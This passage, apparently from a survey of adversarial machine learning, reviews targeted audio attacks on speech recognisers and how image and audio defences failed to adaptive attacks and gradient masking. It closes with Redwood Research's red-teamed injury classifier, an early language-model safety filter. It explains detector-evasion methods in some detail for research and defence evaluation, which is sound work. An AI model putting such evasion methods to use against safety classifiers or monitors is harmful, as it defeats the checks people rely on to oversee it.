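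A single large step along the gradient is often enough to fool an image classifier, but it did not produce targeted attacks on speech recognition. The loss dropped quickly at first but levelled off well before the transcription matched the target. Carlini and Wagner attributed this to the feature extraction and the network's many recurrent steps, which make the output respond very nonlinearly to changes in the input. A tester who tried only single steps would have wrongly concluded that DeepSpeech was safe from targeted attack.

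None of the recordings survived being played through a loudspeaker. Faint random noise could also destroy the effect, at levels where the system could still transcribe ordinary speech. Carlini and Wagner could make the recordings withstand such noise by making the changes about 10 dB louder, or withstand MP3 compression by making them about 15 dB louder, which is roughly three and six times the amplitude. They expected others to solve the loudspeaker problem, as researchers had already solved the equivalent problem for images.

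### Commands inside songs

In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) embedded commands in pop songs because people would choose to play music near their devices. A song can reach many listeners by radio or YouTube, and an attacker can repeat the command several times in it.

Yuan and colleagues attacked Kaldi, an open-source toolkit that many researchers use. Kaldi's neural network estimates which of several thousand phoneme states each frame belongs to, and separate statistical models turn the states into words. Yuan and colleagues gave Kaldi the command in a synthetic voice and noted the most likely state in each frame. They then used gradient descent to change the song until its frames produced the same states. They also shortened the phonemes, as the 2016 white-box attack had done.

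CommanderSong hid 12 commands in 26 songs, producing more than 200 altered files. Kaldi transcribed every command correctly. The changes had less than 4% of the song's energy. When listeners on Mechanical Turk heard such files, the share who noticed something abnormal ranged from 15% for soft music to 28% for rock. None of the 204 participants could make out a word of a command.

To make the attack work through a loudspeaker, the researchers added random noise to the song at every step of the search, so that it would keep only changes strong enough to survive the noise. They knew of no commercial device that used Kaldi, so they recorded the songs with an iPhone 1.5 metres from the loudspeaker and gave the recordings to Kaldi. Across two commands and three loudspeakers, success rates ranged from 60% to 96%.

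These figures are less impressive than they look because they give the share of words that Kaldi transcribed as intended, not the share of whole commands. For the ten-word command "Echo ask capital one to make a credit card payment", a result of 90% could mean that Kaldi got one word wrong every time. The change to the song was also far louder than in the files. Yuan and colleagues called it "slightly bigger", but by their measurements it had over 20 times the energy of the change in the files and about 70% of the energy of the song.

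On average, 65% of listeners heard something abnormal in these versions, but again nobody identified a word. About 40% attributed the noise to the loudspeaker or the radio, and only 2% to the song. This may be enough for an attacker, since listeners who blame the equipment have no reason to suspect an attack.

Some of the songs also worked on a recogniser they had not been built for. Two of three commands, "open the door" and "good night", always succeeded against products of iFLYTEK, a large Chinese speech recognition company, both as files and through a loudspeaker. The third, "airplane mode on", succeeded 66% of the time as a file and never through a loudspeaker. "Open the door" also worked from a YouTube video and from a simulated radio broadcast. But DeepSpeech transcribed none of the songs as the attacker wanted.

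### Changes below the threshold of hearing

Measuring a change by its peak or energy doesn't account for how people hear. A loud tone makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking, and MP3 compression saves space by discarding masked sounds. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) used MP3's model of hearing to find where an attacker can hide added sound.

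The attack computed the threshold of hearing at each moment and frequency of the original recording. During the search, it scaled the gradient by how far the change was below that threshold, so most of the changes fell where listeners were least likely to hear them. A setting let the change exceed the threshold by a chosen number of decibels. The attack also used Kaldi to find the timing at which the target sentence best fitted the existing sounds, which reduced both errors and audible noise.

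In one example, Kaldi transcribed a newspaper sentence about the cost of a Disney project as "I am a space invader coming for you". With a lenient limit on how audible the changes could be, the attack produced the exact target sentence for 98 of 100 random pairings of speech recording and sentence. The lowest result was 91 of 100, for music under the strictest limit. Altering a ten-second recording took less than two minutes on an ordinary processor. The researchers tested the attack only on audio files.

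Twenty-two listeners wearing headphones in a soundproof room then typed what they heard. They got 12.59% of the words wrong in the original recordings and 12.61% in the altered ones, and none understood the hidden text. This is good evidence that the command was unintelligible and the original speech undamaged, but not that the change was inaudible. Other listeners who compared versions side by side usually rated the original as sounding better, although they clearly preferred the masked attacks to ones made without masking.

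Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested audibility more directly. They attacked Lingvo, then a state-of-the-art recogniser that used neural networks from end to end, by minimising

$$\ell_{\text{net}}(f(x+\delta),\,t) + \alpha \cdot \ell_{\theta}(x,\delta).$$

The first term measures how far the transcription is from the target sentence. The second adds up the excess at every frequency where the change is above the masking threshold. Minimising both from the start proved difficult, so the attack first finds a small change that works and then moves it under the threshold. It raises $\alpha$ when the change succeeds, to make it harder to hear, and lowers $\alpha$ when the change fails.

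Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 altered recordings as the attacker's chosen sentences when it received them as files. The chosen sentences were about as long as the originals. By comparison, Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake.

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people on Mechanical Turk and compared their recordings with ones made by the 2018 method:

| Listeners' judgement | Unaltered | 2018 method | With masking |
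|---|---|---|---|
| The clip contains noise | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| The clip is identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |

Carlini and Wagner had called their changes "nearly inaudible" without testing them on listeners, and two thirds of these judgements contradicted that description. The changes in the masked recordings were much harder to hear. A listener who heard only one clip, as a victim would, had little chance of noticing them, but people who could compare the two versions still picked the unaltered one as more natural 66% of the time.

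The second aim was to survive a real room. Sound reaches a microphone directly and also by way of echoes from the walls, and the combination depends on the shape of the room and on where the loudspeaker and microphone stand. A simulator can calculate the echoes that a single click would produce, called the impulse response $r$, and combine them with a recording by convolution, which adds up a delayed and weakened copy of the sound for each echo. The attack then searches for one change that works on average over many rooms $r$:

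$$\text{minimise } \mathbb{E}_{r}\bigl[\ell_{\text{net}}(f((x+\delta) * r),\,t)\bigr], \quad \text{with } \delta \text{ kept small}.$$

At each step, the program picked a simulated room at random and followed the gradient for that room. Qin and colleagues searched with 1,000 simulated rooms and tested on 100 others. Recordings made without simulated echoes, by either the 2018 method or masking, never worked in the test rooms. Those made with simulated echoes worked 63% to 65% of the time, while Lingvo transcribed only 31% of ordinary recordings perfectly in the same rooms.

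Combining the two aims weakened both. When Qin and colleagues applied masking to the recordings made for simulated rooms, the success rate fell to about 50% and listeners reported noise in 83% of the recordings, compared with 6% for unaltered speech in that part of the study. The researchers acknowledged that the attack did not fully work in real rooms, but the next year another team cited it as having succeeded "in real world".

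### Products whose workings are secret

In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) attacked Google Home, Google Assistant, Amazon Echo and Microsoft Cortana without knowing their internal workings. Some members of the team had worked on CommanderSong, and the team first tried its method on Google's transcription service. The service transcribed occasional fragments such as "Hey Google" and "phone".

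Attackers could also estimate gradients from queries. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) lists an earlier attack of this kind on DeepSpeech that used about 300,000 queries and succeeded less than 40% of the time. Such an attack would be expensive against a company that charges for each query, and harder against one that watches for unusual use.

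Chen and colleagues instead trained a small model to imitate the target on the few commands they cared about. They used speech synthesisers to generate ten phrases in 14 voices, varied the speed, added noise, and sent the results to the company's public transcription service. They kept the clips that the service transcribed correctly and with high confidence, since these showed which distortions the system could tolerate. They needed about 1,500 queries. They also added just over seven hours of ordinary speech from a public collection to stop the small model from learning only those phrases.

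The attack then alternated between two models. It used a large Kaldi model, unrelated to the target, to make most of the changes needed for a machine to transcribe the song as the command. It used the small imitation for finer adjustments, and returned to the large model if the result still failed. The program periodically tested a candidate on the real service, and did so more often once some of the right words appeared. In one run against Amazon's service, the transcription changed from "I don't" to "notification" and finally to "clear notification".

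For 98% of the commands, this produced at least one recording that worked on the target device through a loudspeaker. A recording counted as working if the device carried out the command at least twice in up to 30 plays. That may be enough for an attacker who can play a song repeatedly, but the 98% is not comparable with the success rates of the earlier attacks, which counted sentences or words. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* reports a success rate of about 50% for *Devil's Whisper* on files, possibly because that paper counts recordings rather than commands.

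No participant in the listener study could identify a command after hearing a recording once. On the *Devil's Whisper* website, the researchers warn visitors about priming, which had complicated the "call 911" test in 2016, and advise them to try the recordings on people who have not heard of the research.

### Attacks that worked on only one model

*Devil's Whisper* needed an imitation of each target because a recording built for one recogniser seldom worked on another. *The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020) measured how poorly such recordings transferred between recognisers under conditions that favoured the attacker.

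The researchers trained nine copies of DeepSpeech with the same data, architecture and settings, changing only the random seed. This number determines a network's starting values and other chance elements of training. They selected 98 recordings that all nine copies transcribed correctly and ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on them with 11 target phrases, such as "open the door" and "transfer money to my account". They saved 17,243 altered recordings, including both quiet versions and louder ones that the attacked model transcribed with high confidence, and tested them on the other models. None transferred, and the target phrase did not appear even among the other models' ten most likely transcriptions.

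They then trained more copies, this time using the same seed as well, and again nothing transferred. Graphics processors do not always carry out calculations in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences. These add up over days of training, so even identical instructions produce slightly different networks. An attacker who knew exactly how a model was built and trained, but did not have the model itself, could not have used this attack against it.

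Transfer may have failed because the attack stops soon after it finds a change that works. So the researchers tried projected gradient descent, a standard method from work on images that can continue well past that point, and kept only recordings that the attacked model transcribed with more than 90% confidence. They produced at least 240,000 such recordings, and none transferred.

Attacks did transfer when they aimed for a much smaller change in the transcription. The target for each recording was the model's own second choice of transcription, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb". Quiet versions transferred 6.5% of the time and louder ones 40%. When the target was the third choice, the rates fell to 3% and 31%. Louder changes probably transfer more often because they push the recording further past the point where the first model's transcription changes, so it can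 still be past that point for another model, even if the point is somewhere else.

A longer target sentence is also less likely to transfer intact to a second model. Suppose, for illustration, that the second model keeps each character of the attacker's sentence with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. "Transfer money to my account" has 28 characters including spaces, so the chance that all of them survive is $0.9^{28}$, or about 5%. A targeted attack on an image classifier has to produce only one chosen label. Houdini's recordings had made Google Voice transcribe speech incorrectly in 2017, but any incorrect text counted as a success.

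The result is very strong evidence for the case Abdullah and colleagues tested but weaker evidence for a general rule, because the 17,243 recordings came from only 98 originals and 11 phrases, and every model was a DeepSpeech model. They concluded that the difficulty of transferring attacks "stems from some inherent property" of speech recognisers. In their 2021 survey, Chen and colleagues instead blamed the attacks for fitting their changes too closely to one model. They cited CommanderSong, which added random noise during the search and produced songs that also worked on iFLYTEK's products. Their own success in transferring attacks from DeepSpeech to a Microsoft service supports this explanation, and the higher transfer rates of louder recordings also fit it.

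In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues looked for the causes by experiment. They identified six factors that affect targeted transfer: input type, the use of MFCC features, the use of recurrent networks, output type, vocabulary size and sequence length. Many of these distinguish a recogniser like DeepSpeech from an image classifier, which usually works on raw pixels and returns one label from a fixed list. The researchers suggested that designers of other systems might borrow such features to make transfer harder.

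That protection depended on how people built recognisers at the time. Newer recognisers often use self-supervised learning, in which a network first learns from large amounts of audio without transcripts. *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* reports that targeted attacks do transfer between these models, so an attacker can build a recording on one and use it against another without access to the second model's internals.

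## 2017 to 2021: how defences failed under gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Most research on defences against adversarial examples dealt with images, and the rules for judging a defence came from that work. By 2017 researchers had proposed many ways to make a network classify altered images correctly, but most had failed. Several teams therefore settled for detecting altered images and rejecting them. The 2016 classifier for hidden voice commands was also a detector.

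In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors of adversarial images, taken from seven papers, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). They tried each detector against an attacker who did not know it existed and, if that attacker failed, against one who knew everything about it. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack.

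### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

One of the detectors was a second neural network that learned to tell altered images from ordinary ones. It was 98% accurate on MNIST when the attacker ignored it. To attack it, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into a single function. Let $F_i(x)$ be the classifier's score for label $i$, and let $D(x)$ be the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the image. The merged function has one extra label, "altered", whose score is

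$$(D(x) + 1)\cdot \max_i F_i(x).$$

If the best ordinary label scores 8 and $D(x)$ is 0.5, the extra label scores 12 and wins. If $D(x)$ is −0.5, the extra label scores 4 and loses. Any image that the merged function assigns to a wrong ordinary label therefore fools both networks, and a standard attack can search for such an image directly. The attack succeeded every time, and the average distance between the original and altered images grew only from 2.05 to 2.31.

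Another detector worked only because of how MNIST's makers had prepared the digits. It broke each image down into a ranked list of patterns, and altered images contained far more of the lowest-ranked patterns than ordinary ones did. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border pixels, which are almost always black in MNIST and which attacks tend to lighten slightly. The difference disappeared in CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no black border. Even on MNIST, an attacker could avoid detection by leaving the lowest-ranked patterns unchanged.

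The hardest detector to beat used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. It ran the network 30 times on each image and flagged the image if the answers varied too much. The detector still caught 60% of the images altered by the merged-function attack. Carlini and Wagner found that the problem lay in their attack. The detector's measure of variation could change by several orders of magnitude, so no single setting balanced it against the attack's other goals. They then searched for a change that produced the wrong label in many copies of the network at once, each with different parts switched off. This succeeded 98% of the time. The changes to CIFAR-10 photographs had to be about five times larger than before, but people still could not see them.

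Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken. If they had stopped after their first attempt, they would have reported that the detector caught most adaptive attacks.

Even attackers who didn't know about a detector evaded it more often than its inventors had found, because many inventors had tested only weak, older attacks. One detector, which examined the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the images from those attacks. Against a stronger attack it caught 81%, and it also rejected 28% of ordinary images. Carlini and Wagner recommended that researchers report both detection and false alarm rates, test on more than MNIST, use strong attacks and show that an attacker who knows about the detector fails. They said that most of the papers they had examined did none of this.

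Some researchers cited the study to justify testing a defence only against attackers who do not know about it, which its two authors had not intended. In the 2019 guide to testing, Carlini and colleagues reported that the two regretted not explaining that they had included such an attacker to show that some defences failed even against the weakest opponent.

### When the gradient leads nowhere

An attack can also fail because of gradient masking. The model is still vulnerable, but the defence has changed its gradients so that they no longer help an attacker find the inputs that fool it.

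A toy system shows how gradient masking works. It rounds a number $x$ to one decimal place, multiplies the result by 10 and subtracts 5 to get a score. It unlocks a door if the score is positive. An attacker searching by gradient starts at $x = 0.42$, which rounds to 0.4 and scores −1. Nearby values such as 0.41 and 0.43 also round to 0.4, so the score does not change, the gradient is zero and the search stalls. An attacker who relied on this result alone would wrongly conclude that the system is secure.

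The attacker can get around this by computing the score with the rounding and the gradient without it. Without the rounding, the score would be $10x - 5$, which rises steadily with $x$, so the attacker knows to increase $x$. With steps of 0.02, the real score stays at −1 after the first step, rises to 0 after the second, at $x = 0.46$, and reaches 1 after the seventh, at $x = 0.56$, which opens the door.

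The attacker must keep the rounding when computing the score. An attacker who dropped it there too would stop at 0.52, where the simplified score is 0.2 but the real score is 0, so the door would stay locked. The rounding makes the attack slightly harder, because the attacker has to reach 0.55 instead of just passing 0.50, but its main effect is to hide which direction to move in.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) looked for gradient masking in defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. They examined all nine whose inventors claimed security against white-box attackers without a mathematical proof, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, while keeping to the limits each paper had set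 on the attacker.

They divided the cause into three kinds. In the first, "shattered" gradients, some step in the defence has no useful gradient, as with the rounding. One such defence, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros, and a slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged. The attack replaced this step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. The defence's inventors had reported that the model still classified 50% of attacked images correctly, and the new attack reduced this to 0%.

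The inventors had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. They reported that the combination kept 80% accuracy under attack, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust. Gradient masking had weakened the attack used to generate the training examples, and the model had learned to resist only that weakened attack.

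"Stochastic" gradients come from defences that make random choices. One defence enlarged each image by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a black frame. A change tuned to one size and position may fail at another. The defence's inventors dismissed an attack that would cover many more of the possible choices as "computationally impossible". There are about 12,500 combinations of size and position, but an attacker only needs to average the gradient over a random sample of them at each step. Qin and colleagues later sampled simulated rooms in much the same way, so that their recordings would still work despite echoes. This attack reduced the defence's accuracy to zero, from the 32.8% its inventors had reported.

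Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence performs a very long computation, because the gradient is then a product of many factors. A hundred factors of one half multiply to about $10^{-30}$, and a hundred factors of two to about $10^{30}$. PixelDefend, for example, used a second model to make each image more typical before classifying it. Its inventors doubted that anyone could attack the whole system, partly for this reason. Athalye and colleagues used an approximate gradient for the second model's step and cut accuracy from 46% to 9%. Attackers can also search only among images that this step should leave unchanged, which removes the long computation from the gradient.

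Defense-GAN was the one defence that the researchers broke only partly. It replaced each image with the closest one that a particular image generator could produce. The researchers found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would have left unchanged. The real version reproduced them so imprecisely that they stopped working. A second attack succeeded 45% of the time.

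### Signs that the attack is at fault

Athalye and colleagues also listed five results that should make a tester suspect gradient masking:

| Test result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One large step along the gradient works better than many small ones | A search with many steps should be stronger, so it has probably got stuck |
| Black-box attacks work better than white-box attacks | Extra knowledge should never hurt the attacker |
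| Attacks fail even with no limit on the size of the change | An attacker who can replace the whole image should always win |
| Random changes succeed where the gradient search fails | A working search should find whatever blind guessing finds |
| Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate | The attacker has more options and should do better |

The results in the original thermometer encoding paper included one of these signs. Adversarial examples built on a different model cut the combined defence's accuracy to 67%, while the paper's own white-box attack left it at 80%.

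Of the nine defences, the two that did not rely on gradient masking both used adversarial training. The stronger version, by Madry and colleagues, chooses the network's weights $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta}\, \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Bigr],$$

where $\delta$ is a change within the permitted size. The inner part finds the most damaging change to each training image $x$ with label $y$, and the outer part adjusts the network to withstand it. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the results its inventors had claimed. Even so, the model classified only 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, when the attacker could change each colour value by up to about 3% of its range. The method was also hard to apply to large collections of images and gave limited protection against other kinds of change. Researchers had found one defence that lived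 up to its claims, and those claims were modest.

### The 2019 checklist

The 2019 guide turned these failures into a checklist. Its most serious items concern the threat model and adaptive attacks against the complete defence. Many of the others are checks for whether an attack failed for a trivial reason.

Carlini and colleagues advise testers to double the number of steps in an attack's search and check that the success rate does not rise. If it does, the original search had not finished. They also recommend plotting the success rate against the permitted size of the change, until the attack always works. If the size of the change is unlimited, the success rate should be 100% against any defence, so the tester should report how large a change the attack needed.

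Other checks compare different kinds of attack. The tester should try at least one attack that does not use gradients, one built on a similar model and transferred, and, in some cases, 10,000 or more random changes to each input. A white-box attack that uses gradients should do better than all of these. If it doesn't, the defence is probably masking its gradients. Running several near-copies of the same attack adds little, because whatever stops one will probably stop the rest. The tester should also try any new attack on a defence that others have already broken. If the attack fails there, its failure against a new defence is not evidence that the new defence works.

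The guide also asks researchers to release their code and trained models. For the 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them.

The checklist's first item is a warning not to follow it mindlessly, and Carlini and colleagues call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expected some useless defences to pass every check, and noted that some of the strongest known defences, including adversarial training, did not. A fixed list covers only mistakes researchers have already made. To find a new one, somebody has to study the particular defence and try hard to break it, which is awkward for the people who built it.

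### Half a recording and half a transcript

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, asked whether the lessons from images also held for sound. They first tried four simple ways of cleaning a recording before transcription. They rounded every sample to the nearest multiple of 256, smoothed the wave, discarded half of the samples and rebuilt them, or passed the recording through a neural network meant to remove the attack.

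The first three defences often disrupted attacks when the attacker didn't know about them. Yang and colleagues then adapted Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack on DeepSpeech to each defence, and the adapted attacks succeeded against 90% to 100% of the recordings. They concluded that cleaning the input was as weak a defence for sound as it had been for images.

Rounding forced the attacker to add more noise. In one collection of recordings, the average change rose from −36 to −11 decibels, or from about 1.6% to 28% of the original's peak. Part of that increase may come from the attack itself, which altered samples only by whole multiples of 256, although a smaller change can be enough to move a sample to a different rounded value.

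Their own proposal relied on the order of speech in time, a property that still images lack. The detector transcribes the whole recording, then only the first part, such as the first half, and compares the second transcript with the beginning of the first. For ordinary speech the two nearly agree. In one example, DeepSpeech transcribed a complete recording as "then good bye said the rats and they went home" and its first half as "then good bye said the raps". After an attack, it transcribed the complete recording as "this is an adversarial example" but the first half as "thes on adequate". The attacker had tuned the change to the whole recording, so cutting the recording disrupted the attack.

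Yang and colleagues measured the detector by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary recording. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The detector scored 0.930 on one collection of speech and 0.936 on another. It also caught all the CommanderSong recordings they tested.

They then tried three adaptive attacks. The first altered only the opening part of the recording, and succeeded 2% of the time. The second attacked the two parts separately and joined them, which failed because the joined recording no longer produced the intended text. The third, the combination attack, searched for one change that made the whole recording transcribe as the target sentence and the opening part transcribe as the start of that sentence. Its results depended on whether the attacker had prepared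 for the point where the detector cut the recording:

| Detector's cut | AUC, attack prepared for 1/2 | AUC, attack prepared for 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| At 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.665 |
| At 2/3 | 0.957 | 0.653 |
| At a random point from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.889 | 0.785 |

Yang and colleagues emphasised the bottom row and concluded that a detector with a random cut appeared robust in all cases. In the abstract, they wrote more cautiously that the method "is resistant to adaptive attacks considered in our experiments".

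Elsewhere in the table, a detector that always cut at the halfway point did only a little better than guessing once the attacker knew about it. An attacker who prepared for three cuts instead of one also lowered the score of a detector that cut at random points from 0.889 to 0.785. Nothing in the results suggested that the attack had reached its limit.

### Making both transcripts agree

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested this detector and twelve image defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They thought the combination attack was almost exactly the right one, so its poor results puzzled them. It sometimes failed even with no limit on how much noise it could add, which is the third warning sign in the 2018 list and suggested a fault in the attack.

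Yang and colleagues had not released the code for their attack, so the re-testers could not find the fault. They wrote their own version, which minimised

$$L(f(x'),\, t) + L(f(x'_{\text{pre}}),\, t_{\text{pre}}).$$

Here $x'$ is the altered recording, $x'_{\text{pre}}$ is its opening part and $t$ is the target sentence. The loss $L$ measures how far a transcript is from the text the attacker wants. The first term pushes the full transcript towards $t$, and the second pushes the transcript of the opening part towards $t_{\text{pre}}$, the beginning of the target sentence.

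Tramèr and colleagues took $t_{\text{pre}}$, the target for the short transcript, from the finished target sentence, which stays fixed, and cut it to the short transcript's current length. The detector compares the short transcript with the full one, so an attacker might instead try to match the short transcript to the current full one. But the full transcript keeps changing during the search and is wrong until the end, so matching it would conflict with reaching the target sentence. Once both transcripts were exactly right, the program lowered the limit on the noise and continued.

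The attackers chose the hardest version of the detector, which cuts each recording at a random point. Their attack had to succeed with cuts at one quarter, one half and three quarters at the same time, and the resulting recordings also worked for cuts in between. Every recording produced the target sentence and fooled the detector.

The attacker could add any amount of noise, so the useful measure is how much the attack needed. The median of the largest change to any sample, on a scale of 65,536 values, was 41 against the undefended recogniser and 46 with the detector in place. The detector made the attacker's noise about 12% larger, or one decibel louder.

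Tramèr and colleagues had expected to need separate weights for the two terms, but a single weight was enough. Their successful attack was therefore very close to the one that Yang and colleagues had tried against their own defence. When that earlier attack failed, Yang and colleagues concluded that the defence worked.

### An attack with no sentence to hide

A very different attack had already exposed another limit of the same detector. In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) wanted to help dissidents whose government automatically transcribes phone calls and searches the text for keywords. An untargeted attack is enough for these callers, as long as the person at the other end still understands them.

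The attack splits speech into components, such as frequencies, and removes the faintest ones. If the recogniser still transcribes the word correctly, the attack removes more, and if not, it restores some. This needs at most 15 queries and no knowledge of the model. In one result, which gave the paper its title, a recogniser transcribed "No Evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida. In a test, 61 listeners correctly transcribed 90% of the altered speech and 98% of the unaltered speech.

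Abdullah and colleagues ran the detector on 534 ordinary recordings and 266 altered ones, using Google's speech service and making no attempt to evade detection. The detector scored an AUC of 0.527, hardly better than guessing, whereas Yang and colleagues had reported up to 0.936. Before computing the score, Abdullah and colleagues had discarded the 20% of altered recordings for which Google returned no text. Two empty transcripts match perfectly, so the detector would have judged these recordings ordinary, and including them would have lowered the score further.

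The likely explanation is that this attack only damages the speech, without planting a particular sentence in it. A targeted attack coordinates many small changes to produce a chosen text, and cutting the recording disrupts that coordination. When the speech is only damaged, the recogniser mistranscribes the first half in much the same way whether or not the second half follows.

This result is consistent with Yang and colleagues' claim, because the speech-to-text attacks they tested all aimed at a chosen sentence, but it shows that their detector recognised a side effect of certain attacks. The 2016 classifier had the same weakness on a smaller scale, against unfamiliar kinds of hidden command.

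### Thirteen defences with better tests

By 2020, researchers had accepted that a defence needed to be tested against adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost none of the defences in the 2017 study had been tested this way, compared with about a third in the 2018 study and nearly all in their own. They name two of their thirteen that had no such test, so the inventors of at most eleven had tried an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen, although some defences remained partly robust.

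The thirteen defences came from three leading machine learning conferences and were chosen to cover a wide range of ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how often published defences fail. But the researchers settled on the list before they knew the results and reported every case, and the inventors of twelve of the defences confirmed the findings.

Some defences repeated old mistakes. The defence k-Winners-Take-All kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. This was meant to make the gradient useless, two years after Athalye and colleagues had explained why that fails. A tiny change to an image could make the model's output jump. Averaging the gradient over 20,000 random nearby points smoothed out the jumps, and accuracy under attack fell from a reported 50% to 0.16%.

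Another defence masked its gradients by accident. Its code applied an exponential function and then a logarithm, which cancel out on paper but cause rounding errors in a computer. Researchers re-testing it removed these redundant steps and improved the attack in a few other ways, and accuracy fell from 57% to under 5%. Its developers had presented a graph of accuracy against the size of the change to the input as evidence that the defence did not mask gradients, but the graph showed nearly 40% accuracy for changes so large that any model should fail.

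Other inventors tested their defences seriously but gave the attack a slightly wrong goal. One defence gave each label its own detector, and an image had to satisfy the detector for the label the classifier chose. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that its inventors "seemed to have done everything right", and at first expected the defence to survive. But the inventors' attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong labels' detectors, when it needed to fool only one. Targeting one wrong label at a time cut accuracy from 30% to 11%. A second version of the defence fell from 55% to 37%, so it kept some strength.

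The people who re-tested the defences used known techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defences' designers had tried. They attributed part of the problem to copying, since researchers often reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

Tramèr and colleagues therefore warned against turning their own attacks into a standard test. They argued that for any particular attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it, so no fixed set of attacks can establish that a new defence is secure, however many successful attacks it contains. They also doubted that automated attacks were enough to evaluate a defence. AutoAttack, the best automated attack of the time, was run on four of the same defences, and it only partly succeeded against two that their hand-made attacks broke completely.

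### Few defences for speech

Nearly all of this evidence concerns images, because researchers had proposed few defences for speech recognition. Tramèr and colleagues included Yang's detector partly because it was the only defence they had seen at the three conferences that did not deal with image classification. Abdullah and colleagues described it in 2019 as the only method designed specifically to detect adversarial audio. They overlooked at least one other, which the CommanderSong paper had proposed along with its attack.

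Two papers from 2021 tested their own defences against adaptive attacks. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) also compares the transcript of a recording with the transcript of a processed copy. It found that simpler kinds of processing gave less protection against an attacker who knew about the defence. It reported better results from reducing the recording to features modelled on human hearing and rebuilding the sound from those.

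Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues designed *Dompteur* (2021) to make attacks audible, accepting that they would continue to succeed. They removed sounds that people cannot hear from the recogniser's input and trained the recogniser on what remained, so that an attacker could no longer hide a command below the threshold of hearing. Their own adaptive attacks still worked, but listeners could hear the added noise.

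This claim is easier to defend than a claim of immunity, and it suits a device whose owner is in the room. It helps less when nobody is listening, or when listeners blame the noise on a bad loudspeaker, as many did with CommanderSong. The claim also holds only if the defence's inventors found nearly the quietest attack that works. Yang and colleagues ran almost the right attack in 2018 and still misjudged their defence, so an adaptive test by a defence's own inventors is weaker evidence than a failed attempt by outsiders to break it.

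## 2022 to 2024: jailbreaks and the first defences of language models

In May 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described its attempt to build a text classifier so reliable that nobody could find a failure. Its researchers were concerned about future AI systems for which one mistake could be catastrophic, but they practised on a mild task. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and the classifier had to reject that sentence if a character got hurt in it.

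In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) took adversarial training from research on images but dropped the usual rule that an attacker may make only small changes. Their attackers could write any text that described an injury and got past the classifier, much as a hidden voice command could be any noise. As in 2016, no formula could determine which examples counted, so people had to judge them.

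The team trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled excerpts, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each one. Contractors first wrote examples by hand, which added 1,492 to the training data. OpenAI's GPT-3 then paraphrased successful attacks, which added 12,514. In the last round, contractors added 4,904 examples using a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the classifier's score.

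The finished system rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of describing an injury. This threshold threw out about a quarter of harmless excerpts, but readers liked the filtered stories almost as much as unfiltered ones. Contractors with the tool took 26 minutes on average to beat the final classifier, up from 13 for the first. Without the tool, they took 44 minutes, up from 20. The extra training made no visible difference on ordinary excerpts, where the first and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries.

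Four months later, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (Ziegler, 2022), the lead researcher wrote that the tone of the team's original blog post had been "too positive". The project had fallen well short of its aim. A colleague with the tool took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning "telltale signs" of the attacks in its training data. The 2016 detector of hidden voice commands had probably done the same. Ziegler did not rule out adversarial training, because the team's own choices might explain the result. For example, the team had rewarded contractors for lowering the classifier's score, which led them to write borderline injuries instead of blatant ones.

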